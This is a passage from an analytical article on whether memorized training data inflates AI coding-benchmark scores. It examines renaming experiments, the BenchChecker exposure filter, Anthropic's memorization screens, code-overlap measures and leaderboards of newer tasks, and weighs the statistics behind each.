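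Chen and colleagues describe an agent's work on django-11999, a bug in which Django overwrites a user's own `get_FOO_display()` method. With the original names, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` under django/db/models and went straight to the faulty code. In the disguised repository, the same code was in a folder called storage_engine/object_models and generated a method named `render_%s_label`. There, the agent listed files, searched the tests and built a small reproduction of the bug. It submitted the same patch, but took 217 actions instead of 37.

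This example suggests that knowing Django saves a lot of searching, but not that the agent remembered the fix. Even with the original names, the agent had to find and read the code before deciding what to change.

Extra searching could also cause a run to fail, because each run was limited to 250 actions. DeepSeek averaged almost 100 after the changes, so some of its failed runs may have hit the limit before the agent could finish.

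### A control with 19 successes

To test whether the changes themselves make tasks harder, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, all newer than the model. It resolved 17.27% of them both in the original repositories and after all four changes. They conclude that the drop on Verified comes from lost familiarity.

But 17.27% of 110 tasks is only 19. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes on Verified, and the same proportional loss here would have left 14 or 15 tasks solved, a difference too small to detect reliably. Even a loss of five tasks with no gains would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

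Chance could also have hidden a real loss. If the two runs were independent samples, a true loss of 24% would still produce no visible drop about one time in five. The actual probability is probably lower, because both runs used the same tasks. The control is some evidence against a proportional loss, but it can't exclude one. It makes a loss of 11 points very unlikely, since that would have removed 12 of the 19 successes.

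The number of actions is more informative, because all 110 tasks contribute to it. GPT-5.4-mini took only 8% more actions on the disguised newer tasks, compared with 76% more on Verified. If the new names were just confusing, they should have slowed the model down on both sets.

The two sets also differ in their projects. According to *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* (2026), the 110 tasks come from 41 repositories. Most are probably smaller and less famous than Django, so they need less searching regardless of the names used. A model that hasn't memorized a project's layout also loses no advantage when the layout changes. The control therefore can't separate memory of particular fixes from familiarity with the repository.

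Fixes from the same projects would make a better control. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes how to pair each Verified task with a bug fix from the same repository that is not in SWE-bench but has a similar date, issue length and complexity. The pairs are meant to test whether models recall patch lines, but changing the names and layouts in both tasks of each pair would show whether scores fall more on SWE-bench tasks than on comparable ones.

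A similar comparison in Java also relies on small samples. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, replaced names with synonyms and made small changes such as turning one kind of loop into another. All seven models scored 4 to 16 points lower on altered bugs from Defects4J, an old and widely used collection. On GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o scored slightly higher after the changes and GPT-4o-mini scored nearly nine points lower, but those results cover only 37, 17 and 15 bugs respectively. The models may also have seen the 2023 bugs in training, since the bugs predate their training cutoffs.

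The Defects4J drops are probably somewhat too large. De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code. Some of those successes were lucky, so the average would have fallen a little even if the models had been rerun on the unchanged code. This matters most for the weakest model, StarCoder2, which fixed its 36 qualifying bugs in only 14% of attempts.

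The researchers also compared the score drops with how predictable the original code was to each model, since high predictability is a common sign that code appeared in training. For the four open models they could test, the drop was largest on the most predictable code, as memorization would suggest. But for three of the four, the drop grew again on the least predictable code, where memorization is an unlikely cause.

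### New names can be harder names

Programmers choose names to explain what code does. Replacing "QuerySet", which suggests database queries, with "LedgerSuite", which suggests accounting, could slow a model down even if it had never seen Django.

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models to predict the output of short programs before and after renaming, which doesn't change the output. One version used medical terms, which, like SchrodingerRepo's names, are readable but unrelated to the code. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.1% on 96 solutions to competition problems, but only from 76.6% to 75.1% on 37 more conventional Python programs.

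Le and colleagues attribute part of the loss to memorization. When they gave the programs new inputs, Llama 4 Maverick repeated the old output for nine of the competition programs with their original names, and for three to five after renaming. But memorization can't explain the whole loss. On the conventional programs, DeepSeek V3 lost 0.2 points with medical terms and 20.7 points with names made of lookalike characters. Both versions remove the familiar names, so much of that difference must come from how hard the new names are to read.

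In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of new names separately from that of memory, using TLA+, a language for describing how a system should behave. They trained two copies of each model on different halves of a set of tasks, so they knew which tasks each copy had seen. On unseen tasks, replacing the names with random letters lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 4.9 points and Gemma 4's by 1.3, though the drop for Gemma 4 could be chance. On tasks the models had seen, renaming lowered their scores by a further 3.3 and 3.6 points respectively, but these extra drops could also be chance. New names can therefore lower a score by several points even when the model has not seen the task, although random letters are harder to read than a name like "LedgerSuite".

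Tests that require exact names can make the drop after renaming look even larger. In the same work, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10.4 points after renaming under such tests, and many of the required names were not in the task description. When Bisharat and colleagues graded the same answers by behaviour, the drop was 3.1 points.

The same could happen on SWE-bench. In pylint-4551, for example, the existing name `get_visibility` is a clue to the required name `get_annotation`. If SchrodingerRepo renames `get_visibility`, that clue disappears, and a model that follows the new naming pattern may fail even if its fix is correct.

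Renaming may also leave the issue and the code using different words for the same thing. In their Django example, Chen and colleagues describe the agent looking for "display" methods in code where they are now called labels. If the issue still used the old word, any programmer would have needed longer to find the right place.

Their other results suggest that changing names can lower scores even when there is no fix to remember. They asked GPT-5.4-mini 144 questions about the code of three projects outside SWE-bench (Conan, Reflex and Streamlink). Its average score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 after all four changes, and new names alone accounted for 3.95 points of the drop. DeepSeek lost only about half a point. Because these projects are also public, GPT-5.4-mini may have lost some points because the changed code was less familiar, but memory of SWE-bench patches can't explain any of the drop.

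### When familiarity is useful

Even the points that a model loses because it no longer recognizes the project did not necessarily inflate its original score. An experienced Django developer would also be slow in a copy where QuerySet was renamed LedgerSuite. The original score is the relevant one for someone who wants help with Django.

On a company's private code, a model would probably score somewhere between its original and disguised scores. It would probably beat the disguised score because the company's programmers normally choose names that describe their code and use the same names when they report bugs.

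The drops of 6 to 11 points on the full set therefore combine lost familiarity, harder names and perhaps some lost memory of fixes. Memorized fixes probably add less than the full drop to these models' scores, but they could add more, because changing names and layouts may not remove every memory. Much of a project's structure stays the same, and a model that recognizes the project as Django could still recall the fix.

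### Changing the task for other reasons

Chen and colleagues also mention *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025), by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, which alters the benchmark's tasks to make the evaluation of agents more realistic, rather than to detect memorization. A model that had never seen the original tasks might still do worse on the more realistic ones because they are harder.

Changing what the code must do is a more direct test of memory, since a memorized solution may then be wrong. For MaxxBench, Lo and Lo slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites their results: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and a second model's score fell by 15.8 points. These drops are larger than most in SchrodingerRepo, but changed requirements can also make a task harder, and the tasks are not from SWE-bench.

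The changes in *RepoMirage* are deliberately obstructive. They apply to SWE-bench Verified and test whether agents can reason across several files:

- Imports no longer lead directly to the code they load, but pass through a chain of four extra files.
- The file that needs fixing gets a new name, and a folder with its old name redirects to it. Nearby are decoy files that look almost the same but never run.
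- Fixed values, such as numbers that the code uses, move into separate data files.

The average resolve rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 12 points and GPT-4.1 lost 20.

The researchers confirmed that the tasks remained solvable by applying each gold patch, making their changes and checking that the fail-to-pass tests passed. This check was stronger in one respect than the one for SchrodingerRepo. The 17-point average drop is not an estimate of contamination, because decoys and detours would slow down even a programmer who had never seen the project, and the researchers made no comparison with newer tasks.

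The results allow a rough comparison between GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and GPT-5, released four months later. GPT-5 led by 26.6 points on the original tasks (65.0% to 38.4%) and by 30.8 points on the altered ones (49.0% to 18.2%). If its lead had come mainly from recognizing where files were, hiding the right file among decoys should have narrowed the gap. The comparison doesn't show how much of the lead came from memorized fixes, because functions and classes kept their names and GPT-5 could still have recognized the code once it found it.

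## Scores after tasks likely seen in training are removed

Disguising a repository makes its code harder to read as well as to recognize, so either could cause a drop in scores. Removing the tasks that a model probably saw in training avoids this problem because it leaves the other tasks unchanged. If the model scores lower on the remaining tasks than on the full set, the difference is an estimate of how much the full score was inflated, provided the remaining tasks weren't already harder.

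AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders have to infer which tasks were in it. Wu and colleagues built BenchChecker to do this using a model's text output, public code histories and training cutoffs. It counts a task as exposed if the repository was in the model's training data and the fix was still in the repository at the cutoff. The researchers used it to leave out exposed tasks when they compared issues with and without hints.

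### Recognizing a repository from rare words

To test whether a model has seen a repository, BenchChecker shows it the start of a code snippet many times and checks whether any of its answers contains exactly the right next word. A right answer counts as a hit. Since many words in code are easy to guess, Wu and colleagues use only snippets that meet three conditions:

- The snippet appears more than once in the repository, because models memorize repeated text more readily.
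- The missing word is rare in other repositories.
- The code before the missing word gives little clue to it, which they measure by how badly a small language model predicts it.

A model will still guess some words in a repository it has never seen. If P₀ is the probability of guessing one, the probability of getting at least k hits on n snippets by guessing alone is:

p = Σ C(n, i) × P₀^i × (1 − P₀)^(n − i), summed from i = k to i = n

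C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets out of n. Suppose a model completes 20 Python snippets and P₀ is 8%, the value that worked best for Python when Wu and colleagues tuned the tool. A model that was guessing would average 1.6 hits, and would get four or more about 7% of the time and five or more about 2% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, it would therefore take at least five hits to count as evidence that the repository was in the training data. The actual tool also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words.

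The formula assumes that the snippets are independent, which is only roughly true of code from one project. Wu and colleagues remove near-duplicates to reduce the problem. New repositories can also contain old code. BenchChecker was run on 580 repositories created after the reported training cutoffs of three models. It found strong evidence of training for 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model, compared with about 29 expected by chance. One of these repositories collects Java teaching projects, including one that had been on GitHub since 2018.

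According to the test, all 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified were in the training data of every closed model examined, as expected for projects as popular as Django. Because every repository gets the same result, the test does not distinguish between tasks. Whether a task counts as exposed therefore depends only on whether its fix was still in the repository at the cutoff.

### Looking for the fix at the cutoff

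Wu and colleagues reason that companies prefer to train on recent copies of code, since models trained on old copies learn to use functions that no longer exist. A fix that was still in the repository at the cutoff was therefore probably in the training data.

BenchChecker takes the repository as it stood at the cutoff and finds the function that the gold patch changed. It compares each changed piece of code with the code at the cutoff, ignoring comments and formatting. If every piece has a close match, the task counts as exposed. If the comparison is inconclusive, the tool puts the code from the cutoff into the buggy version and runs the benchmark's tests. A pass means that the repository still contained an equivalent fix at the cutoff.

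In astropy-12907, the gold patch changes the end of a single line from `1` to `right`. Older methods of detecting training data measure how predictable text is to a model, and they gave the buggy and fixed lines nearly the same score. BenchChecker only checks whether Astropy still contained the fixed line at the cutoff.

This lookup doesn't involve running the model, so two models that trained on the same repositories and have the same cutoff get the same list of exposed tasks, even if one has memorized every fix and the other none. Where a company had not published a cutoff, Wu and colleagues assumed it was three months before the model's release.

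### Accuracy on models with known training data

Wu and colleagues tested BenchChecker on three open models, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, using The Stack v2 as the record of what the models had seen in training. For StarCoder2 on SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 98% of the tasks the model had seen and wrongly flagged 9% of the others. Four older methods did little better than guessing.

They state that all three models trained on The Stack v2, which includes code up to September 2023. This can't be right for StarCoder and CodeGen2, which came out in May 2023 and must have used earlier data. The mistake probably changes little, because most of the fixes are older than that.

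A bigger limitation is that the accuracy figures don't cover training on pull-request pages or on a repository's full history, where a fix remains visible after the developers have replaced it. The Stack v2 is a collection of repository copies, but a company may also train on these other sources.

The Stack v2 contains all 12 SWE-bench repositories and 78.9% of the Verified fixes. Wu and colleagues also examined five other bug-fixing benchmarks. In their summary, they report that The Stack v2 contains over 85% of the six benchmarks' repositories and over 50% of their fixes, but their detailed counts for fixes are higher, from 62% to 79%.

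### The rescored results

Wu and colleagues applied BenchChecker to 123 submissions on the Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. For each model, they compared the best submission's resolve rate on all 500 tasks with its rate after removing the exposed tasks. The table shows seven of the 15 models. Its last column is a separate calculation that corrects for the difficulty of the remaining tasks.

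| Model | All 500 tasks | Remaining tasks | Rate on remaining tasks | Gap, in points | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 132 | 12.9% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 129 | 33.3% | 13.9 | 11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8% | 141 | 51.8% | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| o3 | 68.2% | 141 | 58.9% | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 174 | 70.1% | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 174 | 74.7% | 4.1 | 1.2 |
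| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 149 | 64.4% | 7.4 | 4.1 |

Every model scores lower on the remaining tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the drop, as a share of the original score, shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025. The first figure is for GPT-4 and the second is for Doubao-Seed, a ByteDance model. Part of the contrast comes from GPT-4's low original score, since losing 9.5 points out of 22.4 is a large relative drop. The year 2023 is when OpenAI released GPT-4, and any test of it on Verified came later, because Verified did not exist until August 2024.

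### The remaining tasks are harder

The gaps in the table overstate score inflation, because the tasks that remain after BenchChecker's filtering are harder overall. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that 8.4% of the tasks in the full set would take one to four hours, but such tasks make up 14.1% of those that remain for GPT-5. The share expected to take under 15 minutes falls from 38.8% to 32.2%.

| Expected time | Tasks in full set | GPT-5 resolved | Remaining tasks | GPT-5 resolved |
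|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 165 (85.1%) | 48 | 38 (79.2%) |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 261 | 179 (68.6%) | 79 | 53 (67.1%) |
| One to four hours | 42 | 14 (33.3%) | 21 | 5 (23.8%) |
| Over four hours | 3 | 1 (33.3%) | 1 | 0 (0%) |

To correct for this, we can ask how GPT-5 would score on the full set if it resolved tasks in each group at the rate it managed on the remaining ones:

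194 × 38/48 + 261 × 53/79 + 42 × 5/21 + 3 × 0/1 = 338.7 tasks

After correcting for difficulty, GPT-5's expected score on the 500 tasks is 67.7%, compared with its actual score of 71.8%. The correction reduces the gap from 7.4 points to 4.1, so the difference in difficulty accounts for nearly half of the original gap. The same correction reduces Claude 4's gap from 6.7 points to 2.9.

With so few tasks left, the corrected gaps for GPT-5 and Claude 4 could easily be due to chance, but those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are probably too large for that.

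The correction is also incomplete, because four time estimates don't measure everything that makes a task hard. Developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for most of the remaining tasks. They tend to rewrite code that is complicated or still changing, and bugs in such code may be harder to fix than the reviewers' estimates suggest.

The results for other models suggest that difficulty matters more than the corrected figures show. The score of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, fell from 42.0% to 26.4%, a relative drop of 37%. OpenAI's o1 was three months older but started much higher, at 64.6%, and lost only 15% of its score. Wu and colleagues take the smaller losses of stronger models as a sign that they generalize better. But if the remaining tasks are harder, weaker models should lose a larger share of their successes even without memorization.

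### Tasks of one to four hours

The largest drops that Wu and colleagues highlight are on tasks expected to take one to four hours. All top ten submissions lost at least 20% of their resolve rate on these tasks, and GPT-5 in the OpenHands scaffold lost 28.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that models depend more on memorization as bugs get harder.

The samples are too small to support this. GPT-5 resolved five of the 21 remaining long tasks, and seven would have matched its original rate of one in three. The ten submissions' results are also not independent, because all ten attempted the same tasks and seven used Claude 4 models.

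The easier tasks don't fit the pattern either. Nine of the ten submissions had a larger drop on the quickest tasks than on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. If reliance on memorization grew with difficulty, the drop should be smallest on the quickest tasks. Three submissions lost more than 10% on the quickest tasks, including one that lost 13.6%, although Wu and colleagues write that all the drops in these two groups were below 10%.

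Drops were larger on the Java tasks of another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, where the top ten submissions lost between 10% and 56% of their resolve rate. Llama 4 had the largest drop. It had resolved 20 of the original 128 tasks, but it resolved four of the 58 that remained, compared with about nine at its original rate.

### Fixes that disappeared before the cutoff

BenchChecker's main weakness is that it counts a fix as unseen if developers removed it before the cutoff. A model may still have learned the fix from an older copy of the repository, the pull-request page or a discussion of the bug. Some "unexposed" tasks would then be exposed, and the gap would understate the effect of training on exposed tasks.

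Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and estimate that it affects few tasks. About 3% of the Verified fixes were in The Stack v2 but no longer in the repositories at the dataset's cutoff, mostly because the dataset included outdated copies. That is a minimum for commercial models, whose developers may have collected the same repositories several times over many years. If a company trains on full repository histories, Wu and colleagues recommend excluding every task from any repository the model has seen, which would remove all the tasks in Verified.

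The problem gets worse with newer models. Later cutoffs give maintainers more time to rewrite old fixes, so BenchChecker removes fewer tasks, leaving 129 for GPT-4o and 174 for Claude 4. At least 45 tasks therefore count as exposed for GPT-4o but unexposed for Claude 4. Yet Claude 4's developer could have trained it on the same older code as well as newer code, since a company's archive can still hold a fix after Django's maintainers rewrite the function.

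By a rough calculation, misclassified tasks could account for nearly half of the difference between GPT-4o's gap of 13.9 points and Claude 4's uncorrected gap of 6.7. Claude 4 resolved 80% of the tasks that BenchChecker classed as exposed. If 45 of its 174 remaining tasks were also exposed and it resolved them at the same rate, it resolved about 67% of the other 129. Its gap would then be about ten points.

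Wu and colleagues could have reduced this bias by scoring every model on the same tasks, such as the ones that remain for GPT-4o. They have published their evaluation data, so others could do it too. A fixed set would keep the classification the same for every model, though not all the tasks would be unseen.

### Exposed tasks that models still fail

Exposure to a task doesn't guarantee that a model will solve it. Wu and colleagues found 30 exposed tasks that none of the top ten submissions resolved. The models edited the wrong place in the code in 16 of these tasks and fixed only part of the bug in another eight.

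One was django-14792, which reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes. The gold patch changes one line in `_get_timezone_name`, a function in Django's general time-zone code. The submission based on Doubao-Seed instead changed a function for PostgreSQL databases. Wu and colleagues suggest that models sometimes apply a memorized patch in the wrong place. A simpler explanation is that the model had not memorized the patch, since it would then normally remember which function to change.

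BenchChecker's gap therefore averages over tasks whose fixes a model memorized and tasks whose fixes were in its training data but not memorized. A developer can look for memorization more directly by comparing the model's patches with the original fixes.

### Anthropic's screens of its own models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it added a footnote about memorization to its SWE-bench results. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a blog post, quotes the footnote, which says that Anthropic's screens had flagged some problems and that Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 held when those problems were excluded. The post objects that Anthropic did not identify the flagged problems or give a score without them.

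Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE Atlas* that Anthropic's headline scores exclude the flagged problems. The footnote does not include this information, or enough detail for readers to work out how much of the 10.9-point lead came from those problems.

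Anthropic published a more detailed analysis in its April 2026 system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. *SWE-bench* and *Benchmark Contamination*, two pages of an independent online guide to the card, summarize the analysis. A Claude model examined each patch and estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized it. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but similarities that any competent solution would share did not. A separate rule flagged comments that matched word for word.

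Anthropic removed a problem from every model's score if any model's patch for it crossed the chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the problems in the three sets below and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The last column subtracts the full 3.5 points from each lead.

| Task set | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead, in points | Lead after the screen, at least |
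|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

The flagged problems therefore account for at most about a quarter of Mythos Preview's lead on Verified. Anthropic concluded that memorization is not a primary explanation for the improvement, and pointed to similar gains on internal benchmarks that it says are not in any training data.

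The analysis also suggests that the newer model, Mythos Preview, had memorized more than the older ones. As Anthropic loosened the filter and let flagged problems back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The flagged problems must therefore have been harder than average for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. According to the guide, this would be expected if Mythos Preview had memorized some hard problems that the older models couldn't solve.

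The screen could overstate or understate the effect of memorization. It flags a problem only if some model's patch resembles the gold patch, and a model that writes such a patch has usually solved the problem. Removing flagged problems can therefore remove more successes from a stronger model's results than from a weaker model's, even if the stronger model has memorized nothing. But the screen misses memorized details that barely affect a patch's wording, such as where a fix belongs or a single name that the hidden tests require.

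All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used one of its own models as the judge. Anthropic can also search its training data, which outsiders cannot do. It did this for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and found most of the question-answer pairs. It omitted the MMMU-Pro benchmark because it could not measure the effect of contamination. A similar search for SWE-bench's gold patches would count how many were in the training data, whereas BenchChecker infers exposure.

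### How closely solutions match the original code

Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI, which also made SWE-Bench Pro, screened solutions to their own SWE Atlas tasks in a similar way. In their 70 refactoring tasks, an agent must reorganize code without changing what it does. Each task is based on a real pull request, although experts rewrote the instructions. For each solution that passed, they divided the number of added lines that appear in both the agent's patch and the gold patch by the number of added lines that appear in either.

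The average overlap score was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. Raghavendra and colleagues understate the overlap when they interpret this as agents sharing a third to a half of their lines with the original and writing the rest independently. Two patches of 100 lines each would need about 68 lines in common to score 0.51, and about 52 to score 0.35.

Even so, the overlap is poor evidence of memorization, because refactoring often means moving existing code. If two programmers move the same function to a new file, their patches will share most lines. On 90 tasks that asked for new tests, the average overlap was only 0.08 to 0.11.

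Averages are also a poor way to rule out memorization. A model could copy five solutions exactly and write the others itself without raising its average much. Raghavendra and colleagues say the distribution of scores is inconsistent with copying, but they report only averages. They accept that their results don't rule out contamination.

Ding, Bi and colleagues at Meta (2026) count the individual tasks with high overlap in *E2E-SWE*, a benchmark that asks agents to build 186 complete programs from written specifications, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. Each specification describes a real project on GitHub, so a model may have seen the original code. They measure overlap by containment, the share of 12-token runs in the model's code that also appear in the original. This is similar to the 5-gram overlap in Liang and colleagues' test of deleted functions, but with longer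 runs.

A shared run of 12 tokens can be ordinary boilerplate, but a program that shares most of its 12-token runs with the original is very unlikely to be independent work. Unlike on SWE-bench, the agent also doesn't have the repository, so it can't copy from it.

| Model | Tasks resolved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
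| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45.2% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that some recent models can reproduce large amounts of public code from memory. The number of tasks above 50% rose from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 to 24 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6 was the only Claude model in Scale AI's screen of refactoring tasks, so that screen would not have shown this increase. Meta has an interest in the comparison because its own model, Muse Spark, has the lowest containment of the 13 models it tested, but the benchmark's code is public, so others can repeat the measurement.

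Reproducing the original code did not help much. Opus 5's resolve rate was 9.6 points higher on tasks above 50% containment than on other tasks, Opus 4.8's was 5.3 points higher, and Fable 5's was 0.6 points lower. Each model had only 24 to 30 such tasks, so all three differences could be due to chance. For Opus 5, only 25 of the 186 tasks are above 50%, so if memory caused the whole difference, it would have added about 1.3 points to the model's score of 67.7%.

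Ding and colleagues wrote new specifications and tests, which can require different behaviour from the original program, so a remembered program may fail. A remembered fix should help more on SWE-bench, which uses the project's own tests. But GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 61.2% of the tasks with at most 14% containment on any of them, so a model can score nearly as well as the best Claude models with little verbatim copying.

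## Scores on newer and private tasks

Researchers can avoid guessing at a model's training data by testing the model on tasks that the data could not have included, such as bugs that developers fixed after the training cutoff or tasks from code that has never been public. A model can't have memorized the fixes for these tasks, so if newer models do better on them than older ones, the improvement must come from something else.

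### Collecting and dating new tasks

*SWE-rebench*, from the cloud company Nebius, automated the slowest part of building SWE-bench tasks, which is getting each project to install and run. The team started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories, and about 153,400 passed the first filters. A language model then read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. As with SWE-bench, a task counted only if the developers' fix made a failing test pass. The result was 21,336 tasks, which anyone can use for training, and a benchmark of 294 tasks that the team keeps adding to.

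The team records the creation date of every issue and pull request. If any task in a set is older than a model's release, the leaderboard marks that model's result as possibly contaminated. The rule is cautious because a model's training data normally ends some months before its release. The team runs every model five times in the same simple scaffold.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, a similar system from Microsoft. An AI agent sets up each project, using only software packages that existed at the time of the bug. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, based on issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers planned to add more tasks every month.

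Using only issues created after a fixed date doesn't keep tasks unseen for long. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data may run to November 2024 and so could include the fixes for many of the 2024 issues. A model released in 2026 could have trained on the fixes for every task in the first release.

An agent can also look up the answer to a new task, because developers have already published the fix by the time anyone runs the test. The SWE-rebench team turns off web search in the commercial coding tools it tests, where the tool allows it. A model's familiarity with a project can also help it on new tasks. One of the hardest SWE-rebench tasks of November 2025 came from SymPy, which is among the 12 SWE-bench projects.

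### A lower score does not measure inflation

Zhang and colleagues found that the same model in the same scaffold consistently did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench, and suggested that models may be overfitting to the older benchmark. Holding the model and scaffold constant is a good start, but the tasks still differ. If the new tasks are free of contamination and leakage, the gap between the two scores has two parts:

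score on Verified − score on new tasks = inflation + effect of other differences between the tasks

Some of those differences make the new tasks harder. OpenAI had developers screen Verified for unclear issues and unfair tests, while Nebius trained a model to predict the developers' grades. On 413 examples, the model graded the tests correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common grade. It graded the clarity of the issue correctly 79% of the time, compared with 80% for always giving the more common grade. The Nebius researchers warn that some tasks may be unsolvable from the issue alone, which would lower scores.

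Other differences should make the new tasks easier. The average SWE-bench-Live repository has 85,000 lines of Python, compared with about 438,000 lines of code in the average SWE-bench repository, so models have less code to search.

The SWE-rebench leaderboard shows how much scores can move when the models stay the same. These are resolve rates, in percent, on the tasks from two consecutive months:

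| Model | January 2026 (48 tasks) | February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (medium effort) | – | 62.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3 | 58.7 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | – | 44.7 |
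| Qwen3.5-397B | – | 59.9 |

The February figures come from SWE-rebench (2026). Most of the January figures come from Wizwand's copy of the leaderboard, *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, but those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from the news site AI-Radar. Wizwand lists 52.9% for Opus 4.6, but AI-Radar attributes that score to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and gives 51.7% for the model without it.

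All six models with scores in both months gained between 13 and 21 points. The tasks differed between the two months, and the team had also changed its method. It removed an 80-step limit, stopped showing models a worked example, and began supplying the names of functions the tests call, for tasks where a correct fix might otherwise fail.

Treating the gap between these scores and Opus 4.6's 80.8% on Verified as inflation would have given an estimate of 29 points in January and 16 in February.

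The renaming experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost 30 points lower on newer SWE-rebench tasks than on Verified, but only 11 points lower on the disguised Verified tasks. Unless the model still recognized most of the disguised tasks, much of the 30-point gap must exist because the newer tasks are harder.

### Successive models on the same new tasks

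Comparing gains between two models avoids much of this problem, because both face the same tasks:

gain on Verified − gain on new tasks = growth in inflation + change in the effect of other differences

If the last term is small, a model that gains more on Verified than on new tasks has probably benefited from contamination. The term isn't always small, because a model near the top of one benchmark has little room to gain there, however much it has improved.

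The *SWE-rebench* paper gives one comparison that looks like contamination. Between the December 2024 and March 2025 releases of DeepSeek-V3, the score on Verified rose from 35.2% to 39.7%, while the score on tasks from March and April 2025 fell from 21.9% to 21.3%. But the newer release also gained 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025. Those tasks predate the March release, so the gain could come from exposure or from chance, and with about 100 tasks in each set, the data can't show which.

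Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 show the opposite pattern. Their published scores on Verified are almost identical, but Opus 4.6 scored 7.9 points higher on the 48 tasks from January 2026. That is a difference of about four tasks, which could be due to which bugs happened to come up that month. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that newer models improve only on the old benchmark, and it fits the evidence that faulty tests were holding down scores on Verified at the time.

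Other recent models had mixed results on the February set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.7 points above Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.6 points below GPT-5.2. Qwen3.5-397B, which joined the leaderboard in March 2026, scored 15 points above Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model of similar size from July 2025. On the monthly set from August 2025, an update to the Chinese model Kimi K2 raised its score from 34.6% to 42.3%.

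Small differences in these results mean little. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points for Opus 4.6, but that covers only the variation between runs on the same 57 tasks. The ranking can also change with another month's tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking led Kimi K2.5 by six points in January and trailed it by one in February.

GPT-4.1 had the best score in the original paper on the March and April 2025 tasks, at 26.7%. Opus 4.6 scored 51.7% on the January 2026 tasks, before the changes in method. This suggests a rough pace of 25 points in about nine months, on bugs that were new each time. This estimate may be too high, since the paper tested no Claude models and one stronger than GPT-4.1 may already have been available. The two sets of tasks may also differ in difficulty.

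Running older models on each new set would give a firmer answer, but the SWE-rebench team stops testing older models. In January 2026, it dropped GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, so the February set can't be used to measure how much the best models have improved since 2024 or even mid-2025. Testing newer models on older sets wouldn't give a reliable comparison either, because those sets are public. Andriushchenko (2026), one of the SWE-rebench researchers, has published 860 leaderboard tasks with everything needed to run them.

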